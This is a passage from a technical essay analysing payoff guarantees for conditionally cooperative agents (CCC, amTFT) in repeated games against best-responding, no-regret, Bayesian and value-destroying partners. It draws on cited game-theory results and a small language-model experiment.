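An agent that could see both players' payoffs could stop the cheating altogether. In 1980 Steve Smale proposed strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that depend on both players' average payoffs so far. Akin (2016), in *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out when these strategies protect the agent, meaning that the partner can average at least the cooperative payoff only if both players average exactly that payoff. CCC fails this test because its partner gets 3.1 while the agent gets 2.85.

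To pass it in the example game, the agent could defect whenever its partner's average payoff is more than 2 plus a third of its own. When the averages are over this limit, the agent defects, and the next round's payoffs to the agent and its partner are 5 and 0, 1 and 1, or −4 and 0, depending on what the partner does. All three pairs are within the limit, so each such round pulls the averages back toward it. In the long run the partner can average at most 3, and it reaches 3 only if the agent does too, so full cooperation is now a best reply.

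A CCC agent lacks the information this limit requires, because it sees only its own average and, in Akin's framework, the limit can't depend on that alone. The limit also doesn't guarantee the agent at least ρ_DD. If the agent cooperates whenever the partner is within the limit, a partner who always defects holds it to about 0.69, well below ρ_DD. That partner earns 2.23 when it could have earned 3, so a farsighted partner wouldn't always defect, but a shortsighted one would.

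### Ties in the partner's best reply

An equilibrium limits what the partner can gain by changing its policy, but not what the agent can lose if the partner switches to a policy that is equally good for the partner. Suppose we change one payoff in the example, so that Destroy gives the partner 1 instead of 0 when the agent defects. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, ρ_DD is still 1, and both parts of the CCC theorem still hold. But a shortsighted partner facing constant defection now gets 1 from either Defect or Destroy. If it settles on Destroy, it is best-responding, and the agent gets −4 in every round.

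The floor therefore also requires that every best reply to π^D leave the agent with at least ρ_DD. This holds whenever the partner has only one best reply, as in the original table, where Defect earns the partner 1 and its other two moves earn 0.

The same difficulty arises in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then best-responds to it. An agent that has fallen back for good is in the leader's position. The usual convention is that an indifferent follower picks the reply the leader likes best. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, reject this convention when there are several followers, and study a leader who plans for the worst equilibrium among them. They think the convention could be reasonable for a single follower. That seems too optimistic for a learning algorithm, which has no reason to prefer one of two equally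 rewarding moves. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, use the convention to define the best payoff a leader could hope for, but do not assume that a learner will follow it.

Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, describe a result by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir that ties can give a leader a whole interval of possible equilibrium payoffs. In games without such coincidental ties, the leader has only one equilibrium payoff, because it can give up a tiny amount to make the reply it wants the follower's only best reply.

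The trick also works in the altered example. Suppose the agent's fallback is to defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the other 1%, chosen at random. Defect now earns the partner 1.04 on average and Destroy earns 0.98, which breaks the tie. The partner defects, and the agent earns 0.99 on average instead of 1. The new fallback is not quite an equilibrium strategy, because the agent would earn slightly more by always defecting. But the floor requires only that the partner's best reply leaves the agent with an acceptable payoff.

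To break ties in this way, the agent has to know its partner's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues prove that a leader who doesn't know them can't always make up for this by experimenting. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any leader strategy, some learner does about as well as the best fixed move in hindsight but keeps the leader well short of its best possible payoff in one of the two games. But a CCC agent's prosocial training already uses the partner's rewards, so the agent could look for ties during training, as long as the partner it later meets has the same rewards.

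### A partner that is only nearly optimal

Few learners reach an exact best response. In the original table, when a shortsighted partner facing constant defection destroys, it loses 1 and the agent loses 5, since the agent's payoff drops from 1 to −4. A partner that gives up δ per round on average can destroy in a fraction δ of the rounds, which lowers the agent's floor from 1 to 1 − 5δ. At δ = 0.1 the agent earns 0.5, the same as it would get by exiting.

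The factor of 5 is the agent's loss divided by the partner's. If Destroy paid the partner 0.9 against Defect, the partner would lose only 0.1 each time it destroyed, and the factor would be 50. As the payoff from Destroy approaches 1, where the partner's two replies tie, the factor grows without limit. The fallback's protection therefore depends on the margin by which the partner prefers the harmless reply. Selfish self-play does not widen that margin, because it stops once neither learner can improve its own payoff.

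A farsighted partner has to make a much bigger mistake before the agent suffers. With α at 0.05, the partner's best possible average is 3.1, and it gets at most 1 if the agent's average settles below τ. So if the partner falls short of its best average by less than 2.1 a round, the agent's average must settle at 2.85 or more. Because the partner stands to lose cooperation, the margin is 2.1, compared with 1 during the fallback itself.

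Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study leaders who plan for such mistakes. The follower may choose any move that earns it within δ of its best reply, and the leader assumes it will choose the one worst for the leader. The leader's payoff never rises as δ grows, and it always stays between the leader's security level and its payoff against a perfect best responder.

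A sharper bound holds for small δ and depends on how strongly the leader can influence the follower's choice. Let Δ be the largest number such that, for each of the follower's moves, the leader has a policy that makes that move better for the follower than every other move by at least Δ. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and δ is less than Δ, allowing for mistakes lowers the leader's payoff by at most δ/Δ. The bound does not apply directly to the example, because no policy of the agent makes Destroy a best reply.

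Gan and colleagues also construct a game in which the maximin policy and the best policy against a perfect best responder each earn the leader at least a quarter of the payoff range less than the robust policy does. So if a partner is nearly but not fully rational, neither an ordinary fallback nor complete caution is necessarily a good choice.

Their follower picks a single move, which makes the agent look safer than it is. Against constant defection, Destroy gives the partner 1 less than its best move, so it isn't within δ of the best unless δ is more than 1, and the agent would appear to lose nothing. The loss of 5δ arises because a learner can spread its mistakes over many rounds, playing a very bad move occasionally.

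Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, distinguish the two kinds of near-best response and show that a learner's average shortfall corresponds to the kind that spreads. If the learner falls short by an average of δ per round, the leader's worst-case loss is proportional to √δ, which is much larger than δ when δ is small.

The altered example, in which Destroy pays 1 against Defect, shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the agent cooperates in a fraction ε of its fallback rounds to break the tie:

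- The agent loses ε per round by cooperating.
- The partner now prefers Defect to Destroy by 6ε. If it gives up δ per round, it can destroy in a fraction δ/(6ε) of the rounds, and each time the agent loses about 5.
- The agent's total loss is about ε + 5δ/(6ε). A small ε makes destruction cheap for the partner, and a large one is expensive in itself. The best compromise is ε = √(5δ/6), with a loss of about 1.8√δ.

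With δ at 0.001, the agent should cooperate in about 3% of its fallback rounds, and its guaranteed payoff is roughly 0.94. In the original table, where the agent starts with a margin of 1, the same partner could lower its payoff only to 0.995.

Lin and Chen also warn about learners guaranteed only to do as well as the best fixed move in hindsight. Such a learner approximately best-responds to a leader whose policy stays fixed, but not necessarily to one whose policy changes. A CCC agent has a fixed policy once it has fallen back for good. Before that, such a learner might not best-respond in either the farsighted or the shortsighted sense.

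### Averages that never settle

The argument for the floor assumes that the agent's average reward settles at some value. Reward ergodicity does not ensure this, because it covers only pairs of fixed policies that choose each move from the current observation. A CCC agent's choice depends on its whole history of rewards, and a learner keeps changing its policy.

Suppose α is 0.1, so that τ is 2.7. A partner could defect until the agent's average drops to 1.5, then cooperate until it is above 2.7 again, and repeat this forever. Each cycle takes about five times as long as the one before, because each new round counts for less in a longer history. The agent's average therefore never settles at τ, and the agent never falls back for good. Akin proves that averages in the repeated prisoner's dilemma either converge or keep moving through a connected set of values, without jumps, because a single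 round barely changes a long average.

In the example game, the payoff floor of 1 still holds despite the swings, as long as the partner never destroys. Whenever the agent's average is below 1, it is also below τ, so the agent defects and earns at least 1 in the next round. The average can still dip below 1, but the dips shrink toward zero. One of Akin's lemmas makes this precise for any rule that responds to a running average in the right direction. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, where nobody can destroy, a CCC agent with α of at most 2/3 therefore earns at least 1 in the long run against every partner, whether or not the partner best-responds.

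This shortcut relies on each round of defection yielding at least ρ_DD. In a larger game, the fallback earns ρ_DD only on average. A player at the lake may catch nothing for many rounds and then several fish at once, and its catch depends on both players' earlier actions. For such games, the floor needs either a third condition, that long-run averages converge, or an additional argument that Peysakhovich and Lerer do not supply.

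### The amTFT theorem

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a different kind of result for amTFT, the agent that punishes for a limited time and then returns to cooperation. It concerns discounted payoffs, and it says exactly what a farsighted partner will do. Let d* be the most a partner can gain, in any state, by departing from the cooperative policy for one step. The theorem requires that in every state

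(partner's value if both cooperate) − (partner's value if both play the fallback) > d*/γ,

where both values are total discounted rewards. The partner then maximises its payoff by following π^C while the agent cooperates and π^D while the agent punishes. If the game starts in cooperation and there is no noise, both players cooperate forever.

The inequality holds only if the partner is patient enough. In the example game, d* is 2. Cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) to the partner and mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the condition is 2/(1 − γ) > 2/γ, or γ > 1/2. Grim trigger, which punishes with permanent defection, has the same threshold. An amTFT agent can punish for as long as necessary, so it can deter any partner that grim trigger would deter.

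The proof treats the partner as a single decision-maker in a world whose state includes the number of punishment rounds left. In such a problem, a policy is optimal if no single departure from it ever increases the payoff. During a punishment, departing from π^D does not increase the partner's payoff, because Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the fallback is the partner's best reply even for a limited number of rounds. During cooperation, a departure gains at most d*. The punishment starts one round later, so the partner's loss from it is discounted by γ, but the agent can make the punishment long enough that this loss exceeds d*/γ before discounting and therefore outweighs the gain.

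If the fallback is not the best reply during a short punishment, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest training another learner to find that reply. The learner would practise against an agent that defects for a known number of rounds and then cooperates, and the amTFT agent could use the result to work out how long to punish.

Against a patient and farsighted partner, amTFT does better than CCC. An amTFT agent that punishes every gain leaves no room for occasional cheating, so it earns 3 rather than 2.85. CCC does better if the partner is shortsighted. The table shows the agent's long-run average payoff in the example game, with α at 0.05 for CCC and two rounds of punishment for amTFT.

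| | CCC | amTFT |
|---|---|---|
| **Farsighted partner** | 2.85 | 3 |
| **Shortsighted partner** | 1 | 0.67 |

A shortsighted partner defects in every round, so it exploits amTFT again after each punishment. The theorem does not rule this out, because it describes the partner's best policy and gives no lower bound on what the agent earns from a partner that fails to find that policy.

Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest fixing this by increasing the safety factor after each punishment, which would restore the floor if the punishments grew fast enough. Suppose they last 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. After ten defections and ten punishments, the agent has cooperated in 10 rounds for a payoff of 0 and defected in 2,046 for a payoff of 1 each, an average of 0.995. But the tenth punishment lasts 1,024 rounds even if the tenth "defection" was only an error in the agent's estimate of its partner's gain.

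## Which learners count as best-responding, and what does the agent earn against each?

A learner can end up best-responding to the agent's whole rule, including the threat to stop cooperating, if it has enough memory and puts enough weight on later rewards. If it lacks either, it will best-respond only to what the agent is doing at the moment. The effects of memory and of the weight on later rewards are easiest to see in the plain prisoner's dilemma when the agent plays tit-for-tat.

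### Learners with and without memory

Littman and Stone paired Godfather, which is tit-for-tat in this game, with two versions of Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates the total discounted reward that each move will bring in each situation, and usually picks the move with the highest estimate. One version, Q0, treats every round as the same situation. The other, Q1, distinguishes two situations, depending on its own last move. Both had a discount factor of 0.9 and chose at random in a tenth of the rounds. Each pair played 100 runs of 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs from the last 5,000 rounds of each run.

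Godfather earned 2.947 against Q1 and 1.383 against Q0. The Q1 result matches full cooperation, given that random choices make even a cooperative Q1 defect in one round out of twenty. If Q0 had cooperated only through its random choices, Godfather would have earned about 1.15. The actual average was higher, and results varied a lot between runs, so Godfather seems to have got Q0 to cooperate some of the time.

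Q0 attributes Godfather's punishment to the wrong move because the punishment comes a round late. When Q0 defects against a cooperating Godfather, it earns 5. Godfather then defects in the next round whatever Q0 does, and the loss lowers Q0's estimate for its move in that round. Discounting doesn't correct this, because Q0 has only one state and therefore estimates the same future payoffs after either move. Q1 can learn that the state after its own defection is worse.

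Littman and Stone also tested Bully, which always plays the move that earns it the most if the partner best-responds. If the partner has several best replies, Bully assumes it will choose the one that is worst for Bully. The table gives the average payoffs of Bully and Godfather in three games.

| Game | Bully with Q0 | Bully with Q1 | Godfather with Q0 | Godfather with Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
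| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.202 | 1.198 | 1.383 | 2.947 |
| Chicken | 3.375 | 3.374 | 2.849 | 2.948 |
| Assurance | 2.850 | 2.850 | 1.387 | 2.805 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully always defects, as does an agent that has permanently switched to its fallback strategy. In chicken, Bully drives straight, and both learners learn to swerve.

Assurance is a game in which each player's best reply is to match the other's move. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. Bully cooperates unconditionally, and both learners follow. Godfather threatens to defect, but Q0 can't connect the threat with its own behavior, so Godfather earns about half of what it would have earned by cooperating unconditionally. Conditional cooperation can therefore be a mistake with a forgetful partner, even when that partner has no reason to defect against a cooperator.

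### How patient the learner must be

Against tit-for-tat, a learner's own last move is all it needs to remember, because that move determines what tit-for-tat does next. Garrido-Merchán uses this fact to turn the game into a decision problem with two states. In state C, tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, and in state D, it is about to defect. If V(C) and V(D) are the highest total discounted rewards the learner can get from each state, then

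V(C) = max( 3 + γV(C), 5 + γV(D) )

V(D) = max( 0 + γV(C), 1 + γV(D) ).

In each line, the left option is to cooperate, which leads to state C, and the right option is to defect, which leads to state D.

With γ = 0.6, the learner does best to defect in state C and cooperate in state D, so it alternates. With γ = 0.8, it cooperates in both states.

The threshold between these two cases is a discount factor γ of 2/3, because defecting once and then making up for it is worth doing only if 2 > 3γ. The learner gains 2 now, by getting 5 instead of 3, and loses 3 in the next round, by getting 0 instead of 3. By a similar calculation, a learner with a discount factor below 1/4 won't make up for its defection at all.

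| Learner's discount factor | Best reply to tit-for-tat | Agent's long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Always defect | 1 |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Alternate | 2.5 |
| Above 2/3 | Always cooperate | 3 |

The agent earns at least the equilibrium payoff of 1 in every row. Q1's discount factor of 0.9 was well inside the cooperative range, but steady cooperation was worth only slightly more to it than a single defection (30 versus 29.3, ignoring its random moves).

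CCC requires much more patience from a learner that starts by defecting, because the agent's average covers the whole history. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.9 has been defecting and can return to 3 a round only by first accepting n rounds with no reward. Returning beats the 1 a round from continued defection only if 3 × 0.9ⁿ is more than 1, so n can be at most 10. With a leniency of 0.1, about a dozen rounds of early defection are enough to make the agent require 10 unrewarded rounds. If the learner defects for longer than this, its best reply may be to keep defecting, which leaves the agent with 1 a round. This can happen even though the learner remembers the whole history and understands the agent's rule perfectly.

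### A deep learner with amTFT as its teacher

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a similar test with neural networks in Coins, the game in which taking a coin of the partner's color reduces the partner's reward by 2. One player, the Teacher, followed a fixed strategy. The other, the Learner, started untrained and learned to maximize its own reward.

When the Teacher always cooperated, the Learner learned to take every coin. It did the same against a trained defector, but much more slowly, because the defector reaches most coins before a beginner can. When the Teacher was an amTFT agent, the Learner learned to leave the Teacher's coins alone, and in the long run both players earned more than they did with a defecting Teacher. An agent that cares only about its own reward would therefore do better playing amTFT than defecting.

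The experiment is also a stricter test of exploitability than a match against a ready-made defector, since the Learner was free to find any form of cheating that earned more than cooperation, and it found none. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to repeat the experiment in the Pong Player's Dilemma, but the threat of a defection phase works there only on a learner that gives a lot of weight to later rewards, and their training algorithm was unstable with such settings. So the evidence that a deep learner can become a farsighted partner comes from one game, in which punishment follows soon after the offense.

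### No-regret learners

A learner's *external regret* is what its best single move would have earned against the partner's actual moves, minus what the learner earned. Many learning algorithms are no-regret, meaning that their average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the partner does. A standard example is multiplicative weights, which chooses each move with a probability that grows exponentially with the total that move would have earned so far.

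In the example game, the regret guarantee pins down what the agent can earn. Let δ be the partner's average regret per round.

- **An agent that always defects earns at least 1 − 5δ.** This is the same floor as for any partner that falls short of its best reply by δ a round.
- **No agent can earn more than 1 + 4δ.** The agent gets more than 1 only when the partner cooperates. If the agent is defecting at that moment, it gets 5, which is 4 more than the equilibrium payoff, and the partner gives up 1 by not defecting. If the agent is cooperating, it gets 3, and the partner gives up 2.

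For multiplicative weights, a standard bound limits the expected value of δ to about 0.044 after 10,000 rounds of this game and 0.0044 after a million. The agent that always defects is therefore guaranteed an expected average payoff of at least 0.78 over 10,000 rounds and 0.98 over a million. Unlike the long-run guarantee for CCC, this one holds for a stated number of rounds.

A no-regret learner thus acts shortsightedly, even if its algorithm is sophisticated. It ends up defecting in nearly every round, so in the long run CCC earns 1 and amTFT earns 0.67.

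The learner can have no external regret and still do badly, because external regret treats the agent's moves as fixed. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) contrasts it with *adaptive regret*, which compares a player's payoff with what it would have earned if it had followed another strategy from the start and the other player had reacted. A partner that always defects against CCC has an external regret of 0 but an adaptive regret of 2, because steady cooperation would have earned it 3 a round instead of 1. A partner is farsighted if it has low adaptive regret against a wide enough set of strategies.

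### Steering a no-regret learner

In some games an agent can do much better than its equilibrium payoff against a no-regret learner. The benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the agent could earn by committing to a fixed mix of moves to which its partner best-responds. In 2019 Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan proved that, under mild assumptions, an agent can secure at least about this much per round against any no-regret learner. In chicken, Bully earns 3.5 by committing to drive straight. In the example game the Stackelberg value is only 1, because Defect is a best reply to every mix the agent could choose.

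An agent that changes its behavior over time can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value. The game below, again with the agent's payoff first, is an example.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Agent plays Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed mix earns the agent more than 0. To profit, the agent would have to play Down more than half the time while the learner plays Right, but the learner prefers Middle against any such mix.

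Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the move with the best total so far. The agent plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. At the halfway point, Left has a total of 50, Right has 0 and Middle has −500. Left stays ahead for another 50 rounds, and then Right leads until the end, because Middle needs the whole second half to make up its deficit. The agent earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, which averages 0.9 per round over the whole game.

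The learner finishes with a total of 0, and no single move played in every round would have earned it more, so its external regret is also 0. But it would have earned 450 more by replacing every Right with Middle. Regret of this kind is called swap regret, and Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed that an agent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against learners without it.

The trick works on *mean-based* learners, such as multiplicative weights, which rarely play a move whose total payoff has fallen far behind another's. Finding a profitable sequence of moves can be very hard, even for an agent that knows the learner's rule and both players' payoffs. Angelos Assos, Yuval Dagan and Nived Rajaraman proved in 2025 that no efficient algorithm always comes close to the best sequence against multiplicative weights unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check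 is also easy to solve.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended the result to a broad class of mean-based learners. They allowed the agent to randomize in every round but still compared it with the best sequence of non-random moves. Even then, an efficient planner must sometimes fall short by a fixed amount per round. Their proof turns a hard problem about networks, finding a large set of points with no two connected, into a game. The agent must prepare a point before collecting a reward from it, and the learner has extra moves that cut off the reward if the agent has prepared two connected points.

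This difficulty does not arise in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent can best-respond in each round to the learner's current mixed strategy, and its total payoff then falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret bound.

The hardness result is a worst-case result for a family of games whose payoff tables grow with the number of rounds, so it does not imply that steering is hard in a game with three moves. It also concerns near-optimal steering, whereas an agent that only wants its equilibrium payoff can play a fixed fallback without planning. If the agent doesn't know the learner's payoffs, the main obstacle is that missing information, which Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar studied, rather than computing power.

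### Learners with beliefs about the agent

A Bayesian learner starts with probabilities for the strategies its partner might be following and updates them as it watches, so an agent can build a reputation with it. In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine considered a patient player who meets a series of short-lived partners, each of whom sees the earlier rounds and best-responds to its current forecast. If the partners think there is even a small chance that the patient player is committed to some move, that player can earn nearly as much as if it were committed.

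The reason is that partners can be surprised only a limited number of times. In chicken with Littman and Stone's payoffs, suppose the partners start with a 1% belief that the agent always drives straight. A partner does best to swerve if it thinks the agent will drive straight with a probability of more than one half. A partner who doesn't swerve must therefore have given that move a probability of at most one half, so seeing the agent drive straight at least doubles later partners' belief that it always does. Six doublings take the belief from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it past 100%, so at most six partners fail to swerve. The agent earns 1 in those rounds and 3.5 in all the others.

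A reputation for always playing the same move earns the agent at most the Stackelberg value, which is 1 in the example game. A reputation for tit-for-tat could earn it 3, but only with a partner who is still playing when the agent reciprocates. Fudenberg and Levine's short-lived partners would defect whatever the agent's reputation.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied Bayesian learners who do plan ahead. The intended application is language models that have had no special training for games. Kang argues that such models don't reliably choose the best action given their beliefs, and act more as if they had drawn one hypothesis about their partner at random and responded to that. The model of a reasoning agent therefore works as follows:

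1. The agent keeps a finite list of strategies that its partner might be following, with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities after every round.
2. It draws one strategy from the list according to these probabilities.
3. It plays a best response to that strategy, taking all future rounds into account.

Kang proves that if every player is such an agent, play eventually gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game. The random draw stops mattering because the probabilities settle on strategies that call for the same reply.

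The theorem has demanding conditions. Each player's list must include the strategy its partner is really following, and play must eventually rule out any listed strategies that would call for a different reply. At least one player must also be able to earn at least as much by Bully's method as the other player could hold it down to, which excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. The example game meets this condition because Bully's method earns the agent 1, while a destroying partner can hold it to 0.5.

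Even where these conditions hold, convergence to *some* equilibrium guarantees the agent little. In the example game, some equilibria of the repeated game give it barely more than its security level of 0.5. The payoff floor of 1 depends on the agent having chosen a particular equilibrium to fall back on.

The theorem also doesn't apply when one of the players is a CCC agent, because CCC follows a fixed rule instead of best-responding to a forecast. It would keep cooperating even if the evidence strongly suggested that its partner would cooperate unconditionally. But the part of the argument about a single player still holds. If CCC is on the partner's list and the partner's observations distinguish it from the other strategies there, the partner will eventually be nearly best-responding to the whole rule, and so becomes farsighted. Whether it then cooperates depends on its patience and on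 how much it defected while learning.

### Experiments with reasoning agents

Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, using three ways of choosing a move. The basic version answered directly, with its reasoning switched off. The "predict, then act" version predicted the partner's next move and replied to it. The planning version followed the three steps above, choosing its hypothesis from a supplied list and simulating future rounds to find a good reply. Two copies of the same version played each other in five games, with 20 runs for each. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round.

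In the final rounds (190 to 200), all three versions almost always made moves that belonged to some equilibrium. The exception was the basic version in a game about selling goods of uncertain quality. This test is lenient, because mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma counts as a success.

Kang then described one cooperative strategy to the agents, told them to expect their partner to follow it, and measured how often they followed it themselves. The planning version did so in at least 99.5% of the final rounds in every game, and the other two versions never did. This fits the theory that an agent looking only one round ahead should settle on a single-round equilibrium, which in the example game would be mutual defection. The other two versions would therefore count as shortsighted partners and the planning version as a farsighted one.

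However, the planning version had a lot of help. It chose from a short list of strategies that included the right one, a separate procedure simulated the alternatives, and its partner was a copy of itself that had received the same hint. The results show that a language model can act as a farsighted partner inside this framework, but they are much weaker evidence about how one would behave with a CCC agent it had never heard of.

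### Partners that no algorithm can learn to work with

Loftin and Oliehoek consider agents that adapt to their partners instead of following a fixed rule, and show that no method of adapting works with every partner. In their simplest example, the agent has two moves and the partner has three. The agent gets 2 if the partner matches its move, 0 if the partner plays the agent's other move, and 1 if the partner plays its third move.

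One possible partner plays move 1 as long as the agent does, but switches to its third move forever if the agent ever plays move 2. Another does the same with moves 1 and 2 reversed. The agent could earn 2 a round from either partner, but it must make its first move without knowing which it has met. The best it can do is choose that move by a coin toss, for an expected average of 1.5 a round.

Partners who never forgive could explain this, so Loftin and Oliehoek restrict the partner to *open-ended* strategies, which let the agent recover from any mistake. If the agent sticks to one move from some point on, its long-run average payoff is the same no matter what happened before. An example is fictitious play, which best-responds to how often the agent has made each move so far. If the agent has played move 1 for a million rounds, it may need to play move 2 for another million before such a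 partner follows, but the partner eventually does.

Forgiveness doesn't solve the problem. Take a game in which the players have N moves each and the agent gets 1 if they match and 0 if not. For any learning algorithm there is an open-ended partner against which the agent falls short of its best fixed move by at least about ½((N − 2)/N)² a round. With ten moves, the shortfall is 0.32. The proof builds the partner to suit the algorithm:

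- If the algorithm eventually settles on one move, the partner plays at random until this has probably happened. From then on it rewards only the move that the algorithm was least likely to settle on.
- If the algorithm never stops experimenting, the partner predicts how long the agent will stay with its current move. It plays at random for that long and would start matching only afterward, so the agent nearly always gives up too soon.
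- If the algorithm might do either, one of these two partners still causes a loss.

This theorem does not threaten the payoff floor, because its agent has a much more ambitious goal. It tries to do as well as possible with each partner, while CCC settles for the equilibrium payoff if cooperation fails. The proof also relies on strange partners, which know the agent's algorithm in advance and adapt with no regard for their own payoff. In a cooperative game, where both players receive the same reward, they would lower their own reward along with the agent's. For some agent algorithms, no computer program could carry out the partner's strategy, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm can succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

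One proposal is to consider only partners who adapt for a reason. One version requires the partner's strategy to be the simplest best response to some belief about the agent. A partner who is certain that the agent will play move 1 has no reason to make a threat, since always playing move 1 earns just as much and is simpler.

### Joining a population that already cooperates

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, obtained a positive result by assuming more about the partner. They assume that the partner comes from a population of no-regret learners, and that any two members playing each other will very probably do about as well as in some equilibrium of the single-round game that no other equilibrium beats for both players.

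These assumptions alone are not enough for an outsider. The members might recognize each other by a code, such as a sequence of opening moves, from which each also learns what the other wants. With two possible moves per round and a five-round code, an outsider who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of getting it right. The members treat anyone who gets it wrong as a stranger and switch to ordinary no-regret learning. The outsider may then never learn its partner's payoffs.

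The agent first watches members of the population play each other. When it meets one, it spends a limited number of rounds imitating what it saw, which is long enough to reach a good joint pattern of play. It then commits to a fixed mix of moves, chosen so that the partner's best reply earns the partner about as much as the pattern did. The partner is a no-regret learner, so it will earn nearly that much from then on.

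Committing early greatly reduces how much the agent needs to observe. The number of games needed grows with N raised to the power 2(h + 1), where N is the number of moves and h is the number of rounds of imitation. With two moves and five rounds of imitation, this factor is 4,096. Imitating a whole game of 100 rounds would make it 2²⁰², which has 61 digits.

The guarantee is of limited use to a conditionally cooperative agent. It bounds how far the partner falls short of a good equilibrium, but not how far the agent does. Loftin and colleagues only expect that the agent will usually do well too. The guarantee's benchmark is also an equilibrium of the single round. In the example game the only such equilibrium is mutual defection, so a population that had learned only to defect would meet the definition, and so would an outsider who defected along with it.

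### Two cooperators who disagree

A second conditional cooperator is not a best-responding learner, because it follows its own rule, which may define cooperation differently from the agent's. Stastny and colleagues found that amTFT agents with different notions of fairness punished each other in a coin game. They also found a less obvious failure in a simpler game, where two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach gives the first player 4 and the second player 1, while Stravinsky gives each player 2.

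Suppose the first player is an amTFT agent that tries to maximize the total payoff, so it goes to Bach. The second is an amTFT agent that tries to maximize the lower of the two payoffs, so it goes to Stravinsky. Both earn 0. amTFT punishes a partner only for gaining by departing from the cooperative policy, and neither player has gained. By the second player's calculation, for example, the first has given up 2 by not going to Stravinsky. Neither agent's running total of its partner's gains ever reaches the limit that triggers punishment, so they can keep choosing different concerts forever.

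The first player can guarantee itself an average of 4/3, whatever the second does, by going to Bach a third of the time. The second can guarantee itself 2/3 by going to Bach two-thirds of the time. Both amTFT agents earn less than these security levels, although neither is trying to exploit or harm the other.

A CCC agent would at least detect the problem, because it monitors its own reward. Two CCC agents that fell back on the game's mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random, would earn 4/3 and 2/3. But the fallback protects them only if both fall back on the same equilibrium. If one plays "always Bach" and the other "always Stravinsky," each is playing its part of a different equilibrium, and both earn nothing.

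Stastny and colleagues' remedy, which lets an agent accept more than one arrangement, also helps here. An agent that noticed a mismatch picked again from its list of acceptable arrangements, so coordination failed only between agents whose lists had nothing in common.

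## Why does the guarantee not cover a partner who wants to destroy value?

Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that CCC does not, in general, give guarantees against adversaries. They leave partners who "actively destroy value" to future work and don't explain what goes wrong, but the problem is easy to see in the example game.

Suppose the partner destroys in every round. The agent cooperates in the first round and gets −4. Its average is now far below τ, so it falls back to defecting, but it still gets −4 every round. Its average never recovers, so it defects forever. After 1,000 rounds it has lost 4,000, whereas exiting from the start would have earned it 500. The partner has lost only 1, in the first round.

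This is consistent with the CCC theorem. "Defecting Doesn't Pay" limits a partner who pushes the agent's average below τ to 1 a round, and this partner gets 0. The limit does not deter it because it is not trying to earn a high payoff.

### What an equilibrium leaves open

Write ρ for the agent's average payoff, as before, and ρ′ for the partner's. The policies π^D and σ^D are an equilibrium if

ρ(π, σ^D) ≤ ρ(π^D, σ^D) for every policy π of the agent, and

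ρ′(π^D, σ) ≤ ρ′(π^D, σ^D) for every policy σ of the partner.

Each line limits what a player can gain by being the only one to leave the equilibrium. A payoff floor for the agent requires a lower limit on ρ(π^D, σ), the agent's payoff when the *partner* leaves, and neither line contains that quantity. When the partner switches from Defect to Destroy, the partner's payoff falls from 1 to 0, which satisfies the second line. The agent's payoff falls from 1 to −4, which the definition of equilibrium allows.

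The argument for best-responding partners filled the gap by assuming that the partner wants a high payoff for itself, and without that assumption σ can be anything.

In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium would guarantee the floor the agent wants against every partner, because ρ′ = −ρ turns the second line into ρ(π^D, σ) ≥ ρ(π^D, σ^D). But CCC is meant for games in which both players do better by cooperating than by playing the fallback equilibrium. The total payoff then depends on what the players do, so the games cannot be zero-sum.

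### Why the prisoner's dilemma hides the problem

Without Destroy and Exit, the example is a plain prisoner's dilemma, and defecting has three properties. It is the agent's action in the only single-round equilibrium. It is also the maximin policy, because its worst case is 1 and the worst case of cooperating is 0. And it is the harshest punishment, because the partner can get at most 1 against it but could get 5 against a cooperator. An agent that chooses its fallback for any one of these properties therefore gets the other two as well.

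Destroy and Exit separate these jobs. Defect is still the equilibrium policy, but Exit is now both the maximin policy and the harshest punishment.

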